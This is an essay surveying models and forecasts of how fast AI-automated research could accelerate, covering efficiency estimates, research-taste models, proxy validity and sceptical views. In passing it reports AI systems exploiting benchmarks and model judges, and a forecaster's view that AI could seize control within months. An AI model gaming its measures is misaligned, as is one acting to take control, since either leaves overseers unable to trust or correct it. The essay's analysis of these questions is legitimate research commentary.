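Forethought divides software progress into efficiency improvements, which let an AI system do the same thing with less computing power, and capability improvements, which let it do something new or do something better.

Researchers can measure efficiency by tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a fixed standard fell by a factor of 18. Capability is much harder to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation and adding a simple interface, and nobody knows how many doublings of software that equals.

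The estimates of r therefore come from efficiency data.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |

A program can score the results in all five fields. The estimates are also imprecise, and the one for image recognition could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4.

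Forethought then adjusts r for effects missing from the data. It raises r by up to a factor of two because several kinds of efficiency gain multiply one another, and by perhaps another factor of two for capability improvements. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers that range to 0.5 to 2 because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep running larger experiments.

The calculation includes hard-to-check abilities only in its adjustment for capability, where they make an explosion more likely. Forethought adjusts for capability because it thinks new capabilities have increased AI's usefulness more than efficiency gains have. That is a good reason to think the data understate past progress, but a weaker one to expect unmeasured progress to continue at the same rate once AI systems do the research, because until now people have judged which changes made the models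 more useful.

A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when measured software doubles, the AI systems' real research output rises only by a factor of 2^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. The condition for accelerating progress then becomes

φ × r > 1.

If r is 1.4, φ has to be above 0.71. Researchers who chased flawed measures could therefore see their scores improve faster and faster while real progress slowed. But this discount shouldn't apply to every gain, because a company that halves the cost of running its AI researchers can run twice as many, however bad its benchmarks are.

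*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises problems with how the estimates measure both research inputs and outputs. Counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields, counts of a company's own staff miss outside research, and the usual output measures don't cleanly capture jumps such as the arrival of reasoning models. The essay also warns that the model is likely to be misleading far outside the conditions that produced the data, which is where people must apply it to describe millions of AI researchers.

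### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research gets its feedback mainly from experiments, which use computing power. If a company adds AI researchers without adding chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. A standard production function gives these results.

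| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double output, so an assumption about elasticity is partly an assumption about whether careful thought can make up for missing feedback.

Forethought suggests several ways AI researchers could get more information from the same chips. They could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and analyse every result in more depth. They could also work on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. More efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. These measures work best where someone can recognise a useful result, because extra analysis can't extract much from an experiment that measured the wrong thing.

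Training time is another limit. If each generation of AI takes months to train, its designers wait months to learn how well it works. Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a system in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it more powerful. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

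### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model starts with the automation of coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

The group dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this method because the forecast date depends heavily on whether the horizons' growth speeds up over time. Changing that assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative avoids this problem, but it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it covers how soon AI research will be automated but not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

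The group has since revised its forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a new favourite measure, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at leading companies, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

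These revisions concern coding, where feedback is fast. Takeoff in the model depends on research taste, because AI systems that choose better experiments get more progress from the same computing power. The model measures taste in standard deviations, a unit for how much people differ. About one researcher in 740 would be three standard deviations above average. Within the human range, the value of a researcher's choices is approximately

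value = 3.7^(z/3),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the typical researcher. Someone three standard deviations above average gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, and an AI system nine above would get about 50 times as much. The group supports the human part of the curve with a survey that had 12 responses, and the model also includes a ceiling on taste. Nobody has data on what happens between the best human researcher and that ceiling.

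In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

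They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI software research speeds up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
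| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it. METR's finding also concerned well-specified tasks. To extrapolate from it to a system that could replace every human researcher, the forecasters have to assume that judgement on poorly specified tasks will improve at a similar pace. They also tried to work out why their August model had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion.

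### Splitting research taste in two

The LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the assumption that judgement keeps up. This model is based on the AI Futures Project's, but it divides the path from an experiment to a useful improvement into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments and pick the best result. They then try it at full scale, where only part of the gain survives, a share that the model calls transfer. Finally, the larger gain on the researchers' chosen measure becomes a gain in what they really want, such as a better model. How much of it does so depends on proxy validity. In outline,

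real gain = gain in the small experiment × transfer × validity.

If a new method brings a 10% gain in a small test, transfer is 0.8 and validity is 0.5, the real gain is 4%.

Improving either transfer (how much of a small-scale gain survives at full scale) or validity (whether a benchmark tracks real usefulness) takes research taste. AI systems can learn to predict transfer because a company finds out how much of the gain survived when it runs a method at full scale. Checking validity, however, requires real-world tests and a way to catch systems that exploit the benchmark.

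In the main scenario, skill at transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the same rate as in the AI Futures Project's model. Skill at validity improves by only 0.5, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If skill at validity also improves by 3, TED-AI arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027.

### Why the delay is so short

The learning rates in this model are per year of progress, not per calendar year. If AI progress is ten times as fast as in 2025, a rate of five standard deviations per calendar year counts as slow.

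For a simpler calculation, suppose AI systems need to improve their judgement of proxies by 3 standard deviations, and progress is now twice as fast as in 2025.

| Improvement per year of progress | Progress needed | Wait if the pace stays the same | Wait if the pace doubles every six months | Pace at the end of that shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 6 months | 5 months | 3 times 2025's |
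| 0.5 | 6 years | 3 years | 14 months | 10 times 2025's |
| 0.1 | 30 years | 15 years | 27 months | 44 times 2025's |

Learning a sixth as fast makes the wait six times as long if the pace stays the same, but only about three times as long if the pace keeps doubling. Slow learning delays takeoff without making it gentler, because by the time judgement catches up, the rest of AI research is also moving much faster and progress can be very rapid from then on.

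The calculation assumes that the pace can keep doubling while judgement is still poor. Low validity reduces every gain, so it would also slow the acceleration. But improvements in coding, computing power and transfer can make up for this as long as validity stays well above zero. For example, if validity is half of what it could be, doubling the combined effect of everything else cancels the loss. Acceleration would fail if validity dropped towards zero as AI systems learned to exploit the measures, as happened in some of the experiments with model judges.

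The calculation also assumes that better AI research makes AI systems learn about validity faster. That is reasonable if they learn by studying past projects or designing better tests, but much less so if they have to wait to see how products, patients or companies fare. If results arrive only fast enough for skill at validity to improve by 0.5 standard deviations per calendar year, the systems will need six years to improve by 3 standard deviations, however fast the rest of AI research moves. Whether the limit is research effort or waiting time can therefore matter more than the difference between 0.5 and 3.

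### How well supported are the two rates?

Some evidence supports a rate of about 3, but it concerns the choice of small experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found a recent trend in TasteVal that amounts to about 6.4 standard deviations per calendar year by the AI Futures formula. If progress has been about twice as fast as in 2025, that is about 3.2 per year of progress at the 2025 pace. The match is encouraging but rough, because TasteVal's trend could be quite a bit slower or faster and the formula is based on very few survey answers.

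TasteVal gives the model it tests a fixed problem and a small computing budget, so it doesn't measure transfer or validity. Transfer should be learnable in principle, but companies complete few of the largest training runs, so they have few cases to learn from. A rate of 3 for transfer may therefore be too optimistic.

Nobody has measured how quickly models are getting better at choosing valid proxies, so the 0.5 is an assumption. There are good reasons to expect slower learning where feedback is poor. Models still do little better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts will prefer, but that measures their current ability rather than how quickly they are improving. The evidence would fit a rate of 0.2 or 1.5 about as well as 0.5.

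ronbodkin's model also fixes the growth of computing power at about 180% a year and divides researchers' time between writing code, judging experiments and supervising agents. It doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be, but it is useful because it makes the disagreement about feedback into a number that people can try to estimate.

### Will other fields catch up quickly?

The AI Futures Project expects a fast, broad takeoff, in which AI surpasses researchers and then, within months, experts in nearly every other field. Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report. Patel, who had doubted that automated researchers would soon solve continual learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

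A broad takeoff requires AI researchers to solve the problem of slow or unreliable feedback in other fields. This is more plausible in fields where people can demonstrate skilled work than in long-range strategy.

Daniel Paleka expects a different order of events in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. Companies that want to win the AI race are all trying to automate AI research. They are already working so hard on this that few easy gains should be left, so automation of AI research should advance fairly steadily. Until they finish, they have little reason to automate teaching or fiction writing, except to earn or raise money. Once they turn to such work, progress there could be abrupt.

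Like Reed, Paleka thinks models now gain fewer skills that developers didn't target than they did from about 2019 to 2023. Paleka therefore expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential in fields unrelated to AI research.

If Paleka is right, AI's current weakness in other fields is poor evidence of a lasting limit. But effort helps much more in some neglected fields than in others. Teaching offers frequent tests and millions of students, and readers can judge a short story in an afternoon. A company that turned to ten-year investment strategy would still have to wait ten years for results. So the abrupt progress that Paleka predicts should be most likely in fields that are neglected but fairly easy to check.

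In 2025, Paleka predicted steady progress in AI research. Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that prediction look weaker, though a delayed gain from one training method may explain part of the acceleration.

### Grounds for doubting an explosion

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) argues the sceptical side of the debate about AI systems improving themselves. Naam later found a specific reason for doubt: a 33-fold gap between time horizons estimated from benchmarks and those OpenAI observed in its own work.

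That 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months, and a forecast based on benchmark horizons would be off by the same amount. Naam also found that the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew more slowly than benchmark scores implied. This is a more serious problem for such forecasts, because the delay will keep growing if this continues. Forecasts based on how much faster engineers actually work avoid some of this problem.

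Nathan Lambert expects AI to speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, because he thinks AI automates only a narrow part of research well, each additional parallel agent contributes less, and computing power remains scarce. Better organisation may make additional agents more useful, as it did when Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction.

Narayanan objects to treating automation as progress. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it fully, and automate many tasks without automating the whole process. Even automating the whole process may not speed up progress. Narayanan's example is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Teams release software only moderately faster, though, and it is unclear how much users have benefited.

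Narayanan expects a similar outcome in research, with AI taking over any task that people understand well enough to specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. Researchers who all consult similar models also risk having similar ideas. For years, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and Narayanan thinks AI could make this worse. People end up aiming for productivity, which is easy to see, instead of true progress, because progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

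This argument applies the concern about proxy validity to a whole field. It is a good reason not to treat the number of experiments or papers as progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. If people can recognise progress only in retrospect, they could also fail to notice it speeding up. AI research also has some measures that are harder to inflate than a count of papers, such as the computing power needed to reach a set loss.

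### What panels of forecasters expect

Surveys of forecasters generally give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey of AI experts and superforecasters about whether the pace of AI progress would roughly triple. Both groups thought this unlikely by 2029, though the experts gave it a higher chance. METR now thinks one company is already progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

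The institute's June 2026 panel considered a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI, which is at least as demanding, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Some of this gap of about two decades comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR reported on Anthropic. The word "every" also matters, because if AI mastered 99 of 100 occupations in 2030 and the last in 2050, the answer would be 2050. A forecaster who expected rapid progress almost everywhere could still give a late date because of one job with very poor feedback.

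Neither side has much of a record on questions like this. Superforecasters have shown skill mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, and this one could take decades to resolve. The AI Futures Project follows AI closely and publishes its reasoning, but its forecasts have moved by years in both directions within twelve months. Frequent revision is sensible when the evidence changes, but it is also a sign that no single date deserves much confidence.

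### Pace, breadth and effects on the world

A lag in hard-to-check fields slows AI research only if that research depends on hard-to-check judgement. For example, doctors could wait ten years for trial results without delaying the discovery of a better training method. Poor judgement about which benchmarks to trust or which ideas to pursue would delay AI research, by 20 months in ronbodkin's estimate. The delay could be far longer if AI systems can improve that judgement only by waiting for real-world results, or close to zero if nearly all useful research consists of improving results on known measures.

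The lag more directly affects the breadth of AI's abilities. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for years before TED-AI does. During that time, AI might far surpass people in mathematics, programming and algorithm design, while its advice on strategy was only as good as that of the experts it learned from. The AI Futures Project expects this period to be short, while Narayanan expects people to remain necessary throughout. They disagree partly about AI research itself, but also about how well an AI that excels at research could learn other work.

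Effects on the world depend on further delays. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. By Amdahl's law, the answer depends heavily on how long their experiments take. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems very soon but think those systems will take a long time to transform the physical world.

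That combination is consistent. In the July keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But slow effects on employment or medicine would not show that AI research was moving slowly. Someone who watched only hospitals and factories could miss a fast takeoff inside AI companies until well after it happened.
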